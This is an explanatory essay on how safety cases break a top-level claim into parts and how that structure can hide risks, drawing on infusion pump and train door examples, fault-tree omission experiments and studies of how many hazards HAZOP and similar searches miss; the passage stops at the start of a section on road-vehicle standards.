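# Does the structure of a safety argument hide or reveal risks?

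## How a safety argument breaks a claim into parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Companies that build or run nuclear reactors, railways, military aircraft and medical devices write safety cases, and some AI developers have begun to. The overall conclusion, called the top-level claim, is usually too broad to check directly. For example, no single test can show that a reactor is safe. The writers therefore break the claim into smaller ones that they can check, and their choice of smaller claims determines which dangers they examine.

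Engineers also use the broader term "assurance case" for the same kind of argument about security, availability or some other property. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, notes in its *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) that there is no universally agreed format for these documents. They range from a few diagrams to large collections of reports.

### Who writes a safety case and who reads it

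A hospital infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's bloodstream at a rate that a nurse programs. After a series of recalls and injuries, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) that manufacturers submit a safety case when they seek clearance for a new or modified pump. Charles Weinstock of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wrote in *Assurance Cases for Medical Devices* (2011) that the agency made the change because it wanted manufacturers to explain why their test results were enough, and no longer wanted to rely mainly on those results and a list of hazards.

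Besides regulators, the hospitals that buy the pump, the technicians who maintain it and the patients who depend on it all have a stake in the safety case, and they want different things from it. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Development* that a customer weighs safety against cost and function, while a regulator cares mainly about safety. They also found industrial safety cases hard to follow. In every one they studied, they had to annotate and cross-reference the text before they could pull out the argument, though the argument was often convincing.

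Kelly points out in *Managing Complex Safety Cases* that one person very rarely writes the whole of a large safety case; several teams, and sometimes several companies, each write a part. They often divide the argument the same way they divide the work.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the pump is safe for use on patients". Evidence is the material offered in support of the claim, such as test results, calculations, design documents and records of past use. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a system with two parallel control channels. The argument is that two channels are enough as long as they fail independently. The evidence is a calculation of how often each channel fails and an analysis of whether a single fault could disable both. Without the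 argument, a reader could not tell what the calculation and the analysis establish.

Even a single piece of evidence needs some reasoning before it supports a useful claim. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) separates a claim about what someone measured from a claim about what the measurement means. For the pump, a laboratory might measure the loudness of the alarm in decibels, but it takes a further step to conclude that a nurse on a busy ward will hear it.

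Two graphical notations are widely used. The London firm Adelard developed Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), which emphasizes the written justification for each step. Researchers at the University of York devised the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the 1990s. GSN calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions", and puts more emphasis on the shape of the whole argument.

### One decomposition step

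Decomposition is the step that replaces one claim with several smaller claims meant to add up to it. Weinstock's worked example starts from the top-level claim that the pump is safe for use on patients. Call this C. The example then divides C by hazard, a hazard being a state of the system or its surroundings that can lead to harm. Two hazards appear by name: overinfusion, when the patient gets too much of the drug, and underinfusion, when the patient gets too little. This gives two smaller claims:

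- C1: the manufacturer has removed or controlled the causes of overinfusion.
- C2: the manufacturer has removed or controlled the causes of underinfusion.

Suppose that the evidence for both is perfect. C still does not follow. To get from C1 and C2 to C, the authors need one more statement, which in its general form reads:

If C1, C2, …, Cn all hold, then C holds.

The side-warrant is the stated reason for believing that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. A claim divided into n smaller claims therefore depends on n + 1 things, the smaller claims and the side-warrant. Bloomfield and Rushby, who call it a "sideclaim", note that in pure logic it could be one more premise. They keep it separate because most of the remaining doubt often lies in conditions of this kind.

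For the pump, the side-warrant would have to establish that a patient can come to harm only by getting too much or too little of the drug, which is false. Weinstock's own summary of the FDA's concerns includes air embolism, in which a bubble of air enters the bloodstream. A pump can deliver exactly the right volume of the drug and still push air into the vein. The diagram's list of hazards ends in three dots, which is reasonable in a teaching example, but in a real safety case those dots would stand for all the hazards nobody had examined.

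Further down, Weinstock divides underinfusion in the same way, into an exhausted battery, a blocked line, faulty calibration and other causes, and then develops the argument for the battery. It claims that the pump warns the caregiver soon enough before the battery runs out, but not so early that the caregiver ignores the warning. Three claims support this: the alarm starts within a set period before exhaustion, staff in that clinical setting can hear and identify it, and the period leaves them time to act. The sample requirements put the first alarm at 15 minutes of remaining battery life and a second at 5 minutes. All three claims can be true and the battery can still run out, if the only nurse on the ward hears the alarm and knows what it means but cannot leave another patient. The gap is in the step from "the caregiver receives a timely warning" to "the hazard is under control", which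 needs its own side-warrant about what caregivers do after a warning.

Some side-warrants are easy to supply. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, imagines a system that must respond within 10 milliseconds and has three parts in sequence, which take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The total is 9, so the claim holds if the connections between the parts add no more than 1 millisecond. A system's safety can seldom be worked out by adding up its parts in this way. Rushby gives the counterexample of an aeroplane, which nobody can show to be safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, because much of its safety depends on how those parts act together.

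CAE has a place for a side-warrant in every decomposition step, but GSN lets an author link a goal directly to its subgoals without stating why they support it. Rushby warns that different readers may then each supply a different reason. GSN also lets an author record the reason as an assumption, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The standard gives the example "All credible hazards have been identified". A diagram can therefore follow the rules of the notation without offering evidence for a statement on which every branch below it depends.

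### Three structures for the same pump

Hazards are only one basis for dividing a claim. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) studied real cases to find the types of step that authors commonly use. Rushby's list of decompositions includes division by component, operating mode, environment and phase of life. At the level of a whole safety case, three structures matter most.

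A hazard-based argument for the pump has one branch for each identified hazard, such as overinfusion or air in the line, and each branch shows that the manufacturer has removed or controlled that hazard. A process-based argument supports the claim that the pump is safe with evidence of how the manufacturer built and checked it, for instance by following an accepted standard for medical software. A property-based argument shows that the pump has or lacks certain properties from which its safety follows, for instance that the flow never differs from the programmed rate by more than a set margin.

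Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Safety Justification Frameworks*, describe much the same three approaches in the nuclear industry, where they are called risk-informed, rule-based and goal-based. They recommend combining them, as real safety cases often do. Even when they are combined, each structure needs a different side-warrant. Arguing from hazards requires showing that the list of hazards is complete. Arguing from a process requires showing that the method catches the faults that matter in this particular device, and arguing from properties requires showing that nothing with those properties could still do harm.

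### The arithmetic of omission

An incomplete division has a cost that simple probability can express. Take the chance that the pump harms a patient during one infusion. Any such harm comes about through at least one of the listed branches or through none of them. Write r1 to rn for the risk through each listed branch and r0 for the risk through no listed branch. Then:

total risk ≤ r1 + r2 + … + rn + r0

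The sum is an upper bound rather than an exact total because it counts a harm twice if two branches contribute to it. The bound holds whether or not the branches are independent.

Suppose a safety case for an infusion pump has three branches, and excellent evidence puts the risk from each at one in a million per infusion. Suppose also that the pump can cause harm in a way nobody listed, with a risk of one in ten thousand, or 100 in a million. The listed branches add at most 3 in a million, so the total risk is between 100 and 103 in a million. Over ten million infusions, the listed branches would account for at most about 30 injuries and the unlisted harm for about 1,000. A reviewer who added up only the listed branches would underestimate the total risk by a factor of about 34.

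If the engineers made each of the three listed branches ten times safer, the upper limit would fall only from 103 to 100.3 in a million. Better evidence within the branches cannot reveal the size of r0 either, because only the side-warrant bears on r0.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar result for confidence, meaning an assessor's degree of belief that a claim is true. Their earlier method had the same form as the inequality above, with doubt about the parent claim at most the sum of the doubts about the smaller claims, leaving the sideclaim aside. They now consider that rule too pessimistic for most purposes. For a division by hazard, they prefer to weight confidence in each branch by the branch's share of the risk, then multiply the weighted average by confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, three branches carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk, and the assessor is 90, 95 and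 80 per cent confident in them, which gives a weighted average of 90.5 per cent. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the division is complete and free of overlap, overall confidence is 89.6 per cent. If confidence in the division were only 50 per cent, overall confidence would be about 45 per cent, because it can never exceed confidence in the division. These numbers are judgments, though, and an assessor who has not thought of a hazard may feel entirely confident that the list is complete.

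### Four ways a risk escapes examination

**The hazard is absent from the list.** An argument that covers only overinfusion and underinfusion omits air embolism, so all of that hazard's contribution falls into r0. Experience with pumps suggests that such gaps are hard for the manufacturer to see. The FDA notes that in some problem reports the manufacturer could not identify the problem and entered it as "unknown". Later analyses traced many of the reported problems to design faults.

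**A risk can be listed but not analysed.** Weinstock reproduces part of a hazard table that the University of Pennsylvania drew up for a generic pump. The row for contamination gives a cause, spillage or exposure to toxins, but the columns for the pump's response, the mitigation and the matching safety requirement are empty. The safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in 2006, also had unfinished entries throughout. In GSN, a hollow diamond beneath a goal shows that the author has left it undeveloped, so a careful reader can spot the gap. Uneven effort is harder to spot. Kelly warns that authors may investigate one part of a case too much and another too little.

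**Risks can arise between branches.** One branch might show that a nurse will respond in time to a low-battery alarm, and another that a nurse will respond in time to a blocked-line alarm. Neither covers both alarms going off together. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an argument divided over two hazards needs three branches: one for each hazard alone and one for both at once. Without the third, the risk from the combination belongs to r0, even if the case lists both hazards and analyses each fully. Problems can also be missed when several teams write a large case, because each team may assume that another is dealing with them. Kelly describes objectives missed this way as "falling down the cracks".

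**The wording of the top-level claim can exclude a risk.** In GSN, an author can narrow a claim's scope by attaching a note of context. The FDA defines an "infusion pump system" broadly, to include the tubing, the network, the patient, the user and the surroundings. A manufacturer might instead claim only that the pump accurately delivers the dose that the nurse has programmed. A typing error by the nurse then falls outside the argument, even though the first hazard in Weinstock's table is a programmed flow rate that is too high, and the FDA lists errors of use among the most commonly reported problems. An omission is a risk within the scope of the top-level claim that no branch examines, so the typing error is not strictly an omission, and it appears on neither side of the inequality. The manufacturer can justify every step and calculate the total correctly, but a hospital that takes "accurate"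 to mean "safe" will still have no assessment of the overdoses that typing errors cause.

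## Why readers overlook what a list of risks leaves out

A reader who suspects that a safety case has missed some hazards can allow for them. In the 1970s, psychologists began to measure how much people allow for what is missing, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When they removed half of the named causes from the diagram, both students and professional mechanics allowed for less than half of what was missing.

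### The car that fails to start

A fault tree is a diagram with a failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below, each of which may branch into its own causes. Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system could fail and how often. A hazard-based argument has a similar structure, so a fault tree with missing branches is a reasonable, if simplified, stand-in for a safety case with missing hazards.

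Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, drew a tree of reasons a car might not start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh covered "all other problems". The researchers asked people to think of 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and divide them among the branches. They told people that the seventh branch was there because the six named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

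Ninety-three college students saw the full tree of causes of car failure. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 26 saw one without the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Removing a branch does not change how often cars fail for that reason, so students with a pruned tree should have moved the missing share into "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 19.5 per cent of failures to the starting system, 14.4 to the ignition system, 5.1 to mischief and 7.8 to "all other problems". When the tree left out the first three causes, the share for "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8 per cent.

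Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for the students and for mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "All other" in the full tree | What it should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
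| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students whose tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief should have moved 39 percentage points into "all other problems", but they moved only 6.2, or about 16 per cent of the right amount. Students whose tree left out the battery moved about 28 per cent of the right amount, even though a flat battery is a well-known cause. Both groups assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches still on the page. The first group, for example, gave the battery 43.2 per cent, compared with 26.4 per cent in the full tree.

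Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as laypeople. That is a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing share, while students with the same pruned tree moved 16 per cent. The mechanics still left out more than half of it. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, so the size of their advantage over the students is uncertain.

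In a second study, the researchers got the same result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. This matters more for a safety case than how people divide the blame among causes, because it bears on the top-level claim. If readers of safety cases react in the same way, a manufacturer that lists fewer hazards will seem to have a safer product. A thorough author may face the opposite problem. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer who explains why each way that nuclear waste might escape from a salt bed is improbable. The audience may become more worried, because they had not known that so many things could go wrong.

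### Headings matter more than detail

The researchers also varied how much detail they gave under each branch, which made little difference. When people saw only a branch's name, they judged it to cause about as much trouble as it seemed to cause with all its details filled in.

People did attribute more failures to a set of problems, about 30 per cent more, when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. For instance, the same faults could all appear under an ignition branch or be divided between an ignition branch and a distribution branch.

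For an infusion pump, this suggests that a short branch on air in the line would help readers remember that hazard more than a long appendix on overinfusion would make them forget it. It also suggests that if an argument has three branches on overinfusion and only one on air in the line, overinfusion will seem like the larger danger, whatever the evidence in each branch.

### Why the missing causes do not come to mind

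The original researchers attributed the result to availability. People tend to judge an event likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it, and a listed cause is easier to think of than an unlisted one. There are at least two other possible explanations, and Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*.

One alternative explanation is ambiguity. Some causes fit under more than one heading, so a person whose tree has no ignition branch might file a worn spark plug under "other engine problems". "All other problems" then gets a lower estimate than the researchers expect, even though the person remembered the spark plug. The other explanation is credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the tree included all the important causes, in which case a low estimate for everything else is a sensible inference.

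To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was. They also measured availability by having people generate causes, and ambiguity by having people sort causes into categories. Availability was a broad problem, and ambiguity that the tree's designer could not remove made it worse. Credibility explained none of the underestimate, although people had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree should look like. So a reviewer who distrusts the company behind a safety case may be no better at allowing for the hazards the case leaves out.

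Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. When someone weighs A against B, the judged probability of A is:

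s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description means naming some of the things it covers, and this tends to increase its support. "Any harm other than a wrong dose" covers the same events as "air in the line, contamination, or any other harm apart from a wrong dose", but most people would find the longer version more likely. Unpacking the alternative makes the original event seem less likely.

The formula fits the students' answers for the pruned tree well. The calculation uses the percentages that students gave in the full tree as a measure of support. It removes the starting system, ignition and mischief, and keeps the support for "all other problems" at 7.8, although that branch now has three more causes to cover. Dividing each remaining branch's support by the new total of 61.1 predicts 43.2 per cent for the battery, 31.6 for fuel, 12.4 for the engine and 12.8 for everything else. The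 students with that tree gave 43.2, 30.9, 11.6 and 14.0, almost exactly as if the removed causes did not exist. The students whose tree lacked the battery branch did better than this calculation predicts, giving "all other problems" 22.7 per cent instead of 16.7. The mechanics also did better, giving it 21.5 per cent instead of 9.7.

Tversky and Koehler also found that the probabilities people give to the parts of an event tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. The effect was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies (a number out of 100 delays), so a reviewer who must give a probability for "some hazard we have not listed" could do worse than the students did.

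### A pull towards equal shares

People who have little to go on besides a list of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely. Decision researchers call this assumption an "ignorance prior". Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) that it affects people's estimates even when they know something about the possibilities. They attribute this to people starting with equal probabilities and adjusting too little. As a result, the probability someone gives to an event depends on how the list divides up the possibilities, an effect called partition dependence.

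*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* presents a model of this, with experimental support, in which a judged probability is a weighted mix of the evidence for an event and an equal split. In a simplified form, for a list with n branches and a cause whose real share is p:

judged share = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × p

In this example the weight w is one half, a value that makes the arithmetic easy and does not come from an experiment. Suppose a cause is responsible for 20 per cent of car failures and appears as one of four branches. An equal split would give it 25 per cent, so its judged share is halfway between 25 and 20 per cent, or 22.5 per cent. If the same cause is divided into two branches of 10 per cent each, there are five branches, and an equal split would give each one 20 per cent. Each of the two is then judged at 15 per cent, for a total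 of 30 per cent. Dividing the cause raises its judged share by a third, although it still causes 20 per cent of failures.

The illustration gives an increase close to the 30 per cent that Fischhoff and his co-authors measured when they split a branch, but a pull towards equal shares cannot explain the results when they removed branches. An equal split among four branches would give "all other problems" 25 per cent. Based on the full-tree estimates, the students whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief should have given it 46.8 per cent. Any mixture of the two would fall between 25 and 46.8, but these students gave it 14.0 per cent, and the other two groups in the table also gave it less than 25. The most likely reason is still that the students never thought of most of the missing causes.

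Later work has found that partition dependence is real but weaker than it first appeared. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated four experiments that Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had published in 2003, using 603 Americans recruited online. In these experiments, the wording of a question affects how people divide up the possibilities. If asked whether Sunday will be hotter than the rest of the week, people tend to think of two outcomes and their estimates move towards one half, but if asked whether the hottest day will be Sunday, they tend to think of seven and their estimates move towards one seventh.

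In the experiment closest to a reviewer's work, people read part of a letter of recommendation and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. In 2003 the median answer was 40 per cent when the question suggested two outcomes and 23 per cent when it suggested one candidate among several. Ding and Feldman found the same effect, though weaker. In the original experiment that asked people to make a choice, 23 per cent took a risky bet under one wording and 11 per cent under the other, but Ding and Feldman did not find consistent support for this result. A safety review ends in a decision whether to accept the system, and evidence that the layout of a list changes people's estimates does not establish that it changes their decisions.

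A reviewer may not avoid the problem by giving a range instead of a single number. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people without special training gave lower and upper probabilities, and their ranges also depended on the partition.

### What knowledge and effort can do

The mechanics' results suggest that knowing the subject helps but doesn't solve the problem. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar result from its first experiment. People who knew more about the subject of a pruned fault tree were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not allow for everything it left out.

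One remedy is to have people think of further causes before they make an estimate, but this may not always work. Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), written for the US defence research agency that funded the fault tree study, describes a related experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff on how people estimate the size of a category. Listing every example they could remember improved people's estimates in one task but made no difference in another. The report warns that where listing does not work, it may make people more confident without making them more accurate. When researchers explained availability bias to people who were estimating the frequency of various causes of death, their estimates did not improve. Both findings concern individuals working from memory, but a reviewer can also compare the list with one that other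 people drew up independently.

Experts have a further difficulty with omissions. In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits* (1996), Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reviewed the psychological research for engineers who assess safety. He thought experts were probably fairly good at finding errors in a design or an analysis, because they recognize signs of trouble they have seen before. An omission gives few such signs, so to judge whether a fault tree is complete, an expert has to rely on having seen complete and incomplete trees for similar problems.

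That kind of expertise takes many examples and feedback on which judgments were right. Mechanics get both, because they see many cars that will not start and usually learn the cause when they repair them. Someone who assesses the chance of a rare accident may go through a career without learning which of the lists they approved were incomplete. If so, safety reviewers may do worse than the mechanics did.

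### From fault trees to safety cases

People in these experiments looked at a diagram and filled in some numbers, rather than reviewing a safety case. A reviewer usually has much more time, can look up accident records and question the authors, and has the explicit job of finding weaknesses, all of which should help. But the students had a branch labelled "all other problems" and a warning that the list was probably incomplete. A safety case need not give its readers either. Weinstock's diagram for the infusion pump, for example, indicated the unlisted hazards only with three dots. The authors may also have looked mainly for evidence that the system was safe when they wrote the safety case.

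The comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers judged the pruned trees against other people's estimates from the full tree rather than records of why cars actually fail to start. Support theory and partition dependence both imply that naming causes separately inflates their total, so part of the gap between 46.8 and 14.0 per cent may come from students with the full tree giving too much to the starting system, ignition and mischief. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the full tree had inflated the combined share by half, "all other problems" should still have received about 31 per cent, more than twice what students with the pruned tree gave it.

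Strigini accepted that results from small experiments are hard to generalize to people at large, let alone to particular experts, and noted that researchers disagree about how good people are at intuitive statistics. He still thought the experiments were enough to refute the idea that intuitive judgment can generally be trusted. If he is right, anyone who relies on an expert's judgment that a list is complete needs a specific reason to trust that expert on that kind of list.

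An expert's confidence that a list of risks is complete is weak evidence that it is. Slovic and colleagues describe a test by Hynes and Vanmarcke, who asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have an even chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. Bloomfield and Rushby's calculation for an argument divided by hazard depends on a similar judgment, the assessor's confidence that the division is complete. An assessor who puts that confidence at 99 per cent usually has no comparable way to test it.

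## Arguments organised by hazard

A hazard-based argument starts with a search for hazards, and its branches can cover only what that search finds. *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, says the search should enable operators and their workforce to know about existing hazards that could lead to a major accident and to recognize new ones before introducing them.

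### From the hazard log to the conclusion

*Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes the usual steps before the argument begins. The worked example in *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017), a train door controller, shows what each step produces.

1. Engineers describe the system and its surroundings. The controller opens the doors when a passenger or the conductor asks, and closes them when the conductor asks.
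2. They identify hazards. The train might leave with its doors open, or the doors might stay closed in an emergency.
3. They enter each hazard in a hazard log, a working record that they keep up to date through design and testing.
4. They rate how severe the consequences would be and how likely they are, which together give the risk. They revise these ratings as the design changes and as data arrive from the system in use.
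5. They set safety requirements that reduce each risk. The doors must stay locked while the train is moving, for example, and the train must not move until they are locked. A requirement often comes with a maximum failure rate. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, the strictest of four levels allows a continuously running function at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and the loosest allows one in 100,000.
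6. They assign the requirements to components. A component that serves several requirements must meet the strictest of them, unless the engineers can show that its functions are kept well apart.
7. They argue each branch, showing that the design meets the requirements for that hazard.
8. They conclude that the system is safe enough.

In the branch of the argument about a train leaving with its doors open, Gleirscher and Carlan use a fault tree to find combinations of failures that could cause this, such as a faulty optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors. The remedy is to fit more robust sensors. Three claims support it: the engineers specified what the new sensors must do, changed the design to include them, and checked the result. A second line of argument starts from a component, the controller. If it calculates the wrong door position, added fault detection should catch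 the error.

The main strength of this structure is that a reader can trace a specific harm to a specific control and the test of that control. If a train did leave with its doors open, investigators could work out which claim had been false. Gleirscher and Carlan complain that many published argument patterns include the claim that engineers have dealt with a hazard but don't show how or why the control works.

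### From "every identified hazard" to "every hazard"

Sound branches establish that every hazard in the log is under control, but the top-level claim requires every hazard the system has to be under control. The side-warrant must therefore show that the log contains all of the system's hazards. This step is easy to forget because "we have controlled every hazard we identified" is worded almost the same as "we have controlled every hazard".

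A widely used template from the University of York, in Hawkins and Kelly's *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, begins with the claim that a piece of software is acceptably safe to operate within a larger system. It divides this claim into one branch for each hazard the software could contribute to. The missing premise, "All system hazards have been correctly identified", appears as an assumption next to the top-level claim. Hawkins and Kelly explain that only people looking at the whole system can identify its hazards, so the software team may make this assumption as long as someone else demonstrates that it is true.

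One level down, the template is stricter about a very similar question. For each hazard, the argument must include a claim that the ways the software could contribute to it have been completely and correctly identified. This claim needs its own supporting argument, because it is the reason for believing that the branches are enough. Elsewhere in the catalogue, Hawkins and Kelly discuss a claim about safety requirements and warn that replacing such an argument with an assumption would significantly reduce assurance. The same is true of the assumption about hazards. If the software team relies on the system team to show that the hazard list is complete, and the system team never does, each team's diagram can look finished even though nobody has supported the step from L to H.

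### How much a hazard search finds

The best-known method for finding hazards in chemical plants is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI helped to develop in the 1960s. A team divides a plant's drawings into sections and, for each section, works through a list of deviations from the intended operation, such as too much pressure or too little flow. The team looks for possible causes of each deviation, works out the consequences, notes the existing safeguards and recommends changes. Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, call it the main tool for identifying process risks but add that it cannot guarantee a review of every possibility. The work is slow and tiring, and they report that a team that has spent the morning on it gets much less done in the afternoon.

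Researchers cannot count hazards that nobody has found, so they have compared the hazards that searches did find with accidents or with a second list of hazards.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, evaluated HAZOP and three other methods using descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a databank. For each factor that contributed to an incident, they judged whether one of the methods would have identified it in a plant-wide analysis. The methods scored 0.55 overall. They did best on physical equipment (0.66) and worse on human actions (0.49) and on management and information (0.33). Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of the state of the plant were the hardest to find.

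These figures pool four methods, so HAZOP alone may have done better or worse. The people who judged what an analysis would have found also already knew what had gone wrong. Hindsight probably made the causes seem easier to find, so the real scores are probably lower.

Suokas's earlier dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, tested the methods more directly. Analysts studied the same object independently, and Suokas compared their results with each other, with the results of other methods and with records of real accidents. The analyses produced much useful information but left clear gaps. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to the kind of search involved. HAZOP gives a team prompts for its imagination, not an algorithm that would lead any two teams to the same list of hazards.

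In *Results Matter*, MacGregor took HAZOPs that three companies had commissioned and were satisfied with, and compared them with a second analysis of the same oil and gas facilities. In the second method, analysts follow the flow through the plant and work out what happens when each component fails. At a heavy oil facility, the HAZOP team listed 58 distinct causes of trouble, while the second method produced 93. At a natural gas well, the numbers were 67 and 119.

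The HAZOP at the oil facility found 58 causes and the second method found 93, but the two lists only partly overlapped. The HAZOP's list included five causes that an analyst could not have found from the drawings, such as problems with where equipment stood. The lists therefore had at most 53 causes in common and at least 98 between them, of which the HAZOP found no more than 59 per cent. MacGregor was promoting the second method. A count of causes is also a poor guide to their importance, since one relief valve may protect a vessel against ten causes of high pressure, including some that nobody listed.

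The counts for each section of the plant are more informative than the totals. At the oil facility, the HAZOP team listed almost as many causes as the second method for the first section, but for the last section it listed only 2, compared with the second method's 10. MacGregor suggests that the team had become tired or was running out of time. There was no such decline at the gas well.

Similar differences appear outside the chemical industry. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) examined a London service that monitors patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two teams, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, analysed the service on the same day with the same facilitators. One team asked "what if?" at each step of the work and found 61 risks in two hours. The other examined how each step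 could fail and found 72 in six hours. Fewer than half the risks on either list appeared on the other, so each team missed at least about a quarter of the roughly 100 or more risks they found between them. Neither list overlapped much with the risks identified in earlier incident investigations, staff interviews and board meetings.

The two teams used different methods, which could explain part of the disagreement. But Potts and colleagues also cite a test in which two groups applied the same method to the same process of care, and only a few risks appeared on both lists.

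Accident investigations confirm that missed hazards matter. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009) draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. According to MacGregor's summary, it covers 21 major incidents between 1998 and 2008, in which 39 people died and 282 were injured, and the most common contributing factor was that the hazard analysis had failed to identify a credible cause. These investigations cannot show how often hazard analyses miss hazards, because the sample excludes plants where the analysis worked and no major incident occurred.

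Duguid (2008), in *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries*, found an "unsatisfactory or absent" HAZOP in 38 per cent of 1,000 incidents. The share fell from 60 per cent before 1970 to 27 per cent in 2000–2005. The fall is some evidence that HAZOP helps, although many of the earliest plants could not have had one because the method was new or did not yet exist. The category also combines poor studies with missing ones, so the figures do not measure how much a completed study overlooks.

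None of this research measures the share of all hazards that a HAZOP finds, because none of the researchers had a complete list. When they could compare a competent search with another source, though, the search had often missed a third or more of the hazards known from that source. An assessor would need unusually good evidence to be 99 per cent confident that a hazard list is complete.

### Harm that no single branch contains

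A longer list would help with some of the missing hazards, but others are hard to find because of how the argument divides up the system.

An argument organised by hazard can miss risks such as interactions between controls. Gleirscher and Carlan require that the train not move while its doors are unlocked, and that passengers be able to open the doors by hand once it has stopped in an emergency. Suppose a train stops in a smoky tunnel and a passenger opens a door. Both controls have worked and each branch of the argument is still true, but the train cannot drive out of the smoke because the door is open.

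Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued for years that accidents of this kind need a different sort of analysis. Pasman and Rogers report Leveson's view that components which each work correctly can still interact to cause an accident, and that nobody can identify all such accidents without considering the system as a whole. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) extends the criticism to the standard tools, including HAZOP and fault trees, whose assumptions about the causes of accidents are "no longer complete" for systems that depend heavily on computers. Leveson has an interest in this view, having developed a competing method, STPA, but the train in the tunnel shows that the problem is real.

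Common causes are another difficulty. A fault tree may show that an accident requires two sensors to fail on the same trip. If each fails on one trip in 1,000, and they fail independently, both will fail on one trip in a million. But if a fault in their shared wiring also disables both on one trip in 10,000, the chance of losing both rises to about 101 in a million, roughly 100 times higher, even though each sensor still fails on about one trip in 1,000. Gleirscher and Carlan leave common causes out of their pattern for simplicity and note that special versions of the techniques can handle them.

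A section-by-section search can miss common causes for the same reason. At the heavy oil facility that MacGregor studied, the HAZOP team listed no plant-wide failures, such as a loss of electrical power or of the compressed air that drives the instruments. A power cut affects the whole plant, so it does not belong to any one section.

Software can cause harm even when it does exactly what its designers specified. Hawkins and Kelly criticize an earlier set of software argument patterns by Weaver for concentrating on known failure modes, the ways engineers expect a component to fail. They agree that engineers must deal with these, but say other aspects of software assurance deserve similar prominence. They also find the patterns too rigid for new technologies, which may need a different argument.

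Their own patterns follow the software through successive levels of design. At each level, the engineers argue that they have correctly carried down the safety requirements from the level above and have looked for new hazardous behaviour that their design decisions could introduce. This can catch a misunderstood requirement, which a list of component failures would miss. It helps less when the top-level requirement was itself inadequate.

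### Road vehicles and harm without a malfunction

Car manufacturers ran into this limit when they began to fit cameras and radar that interpret the road. The industry's main safety standard for electronics, ISO 26262, first published in 2011, defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems.

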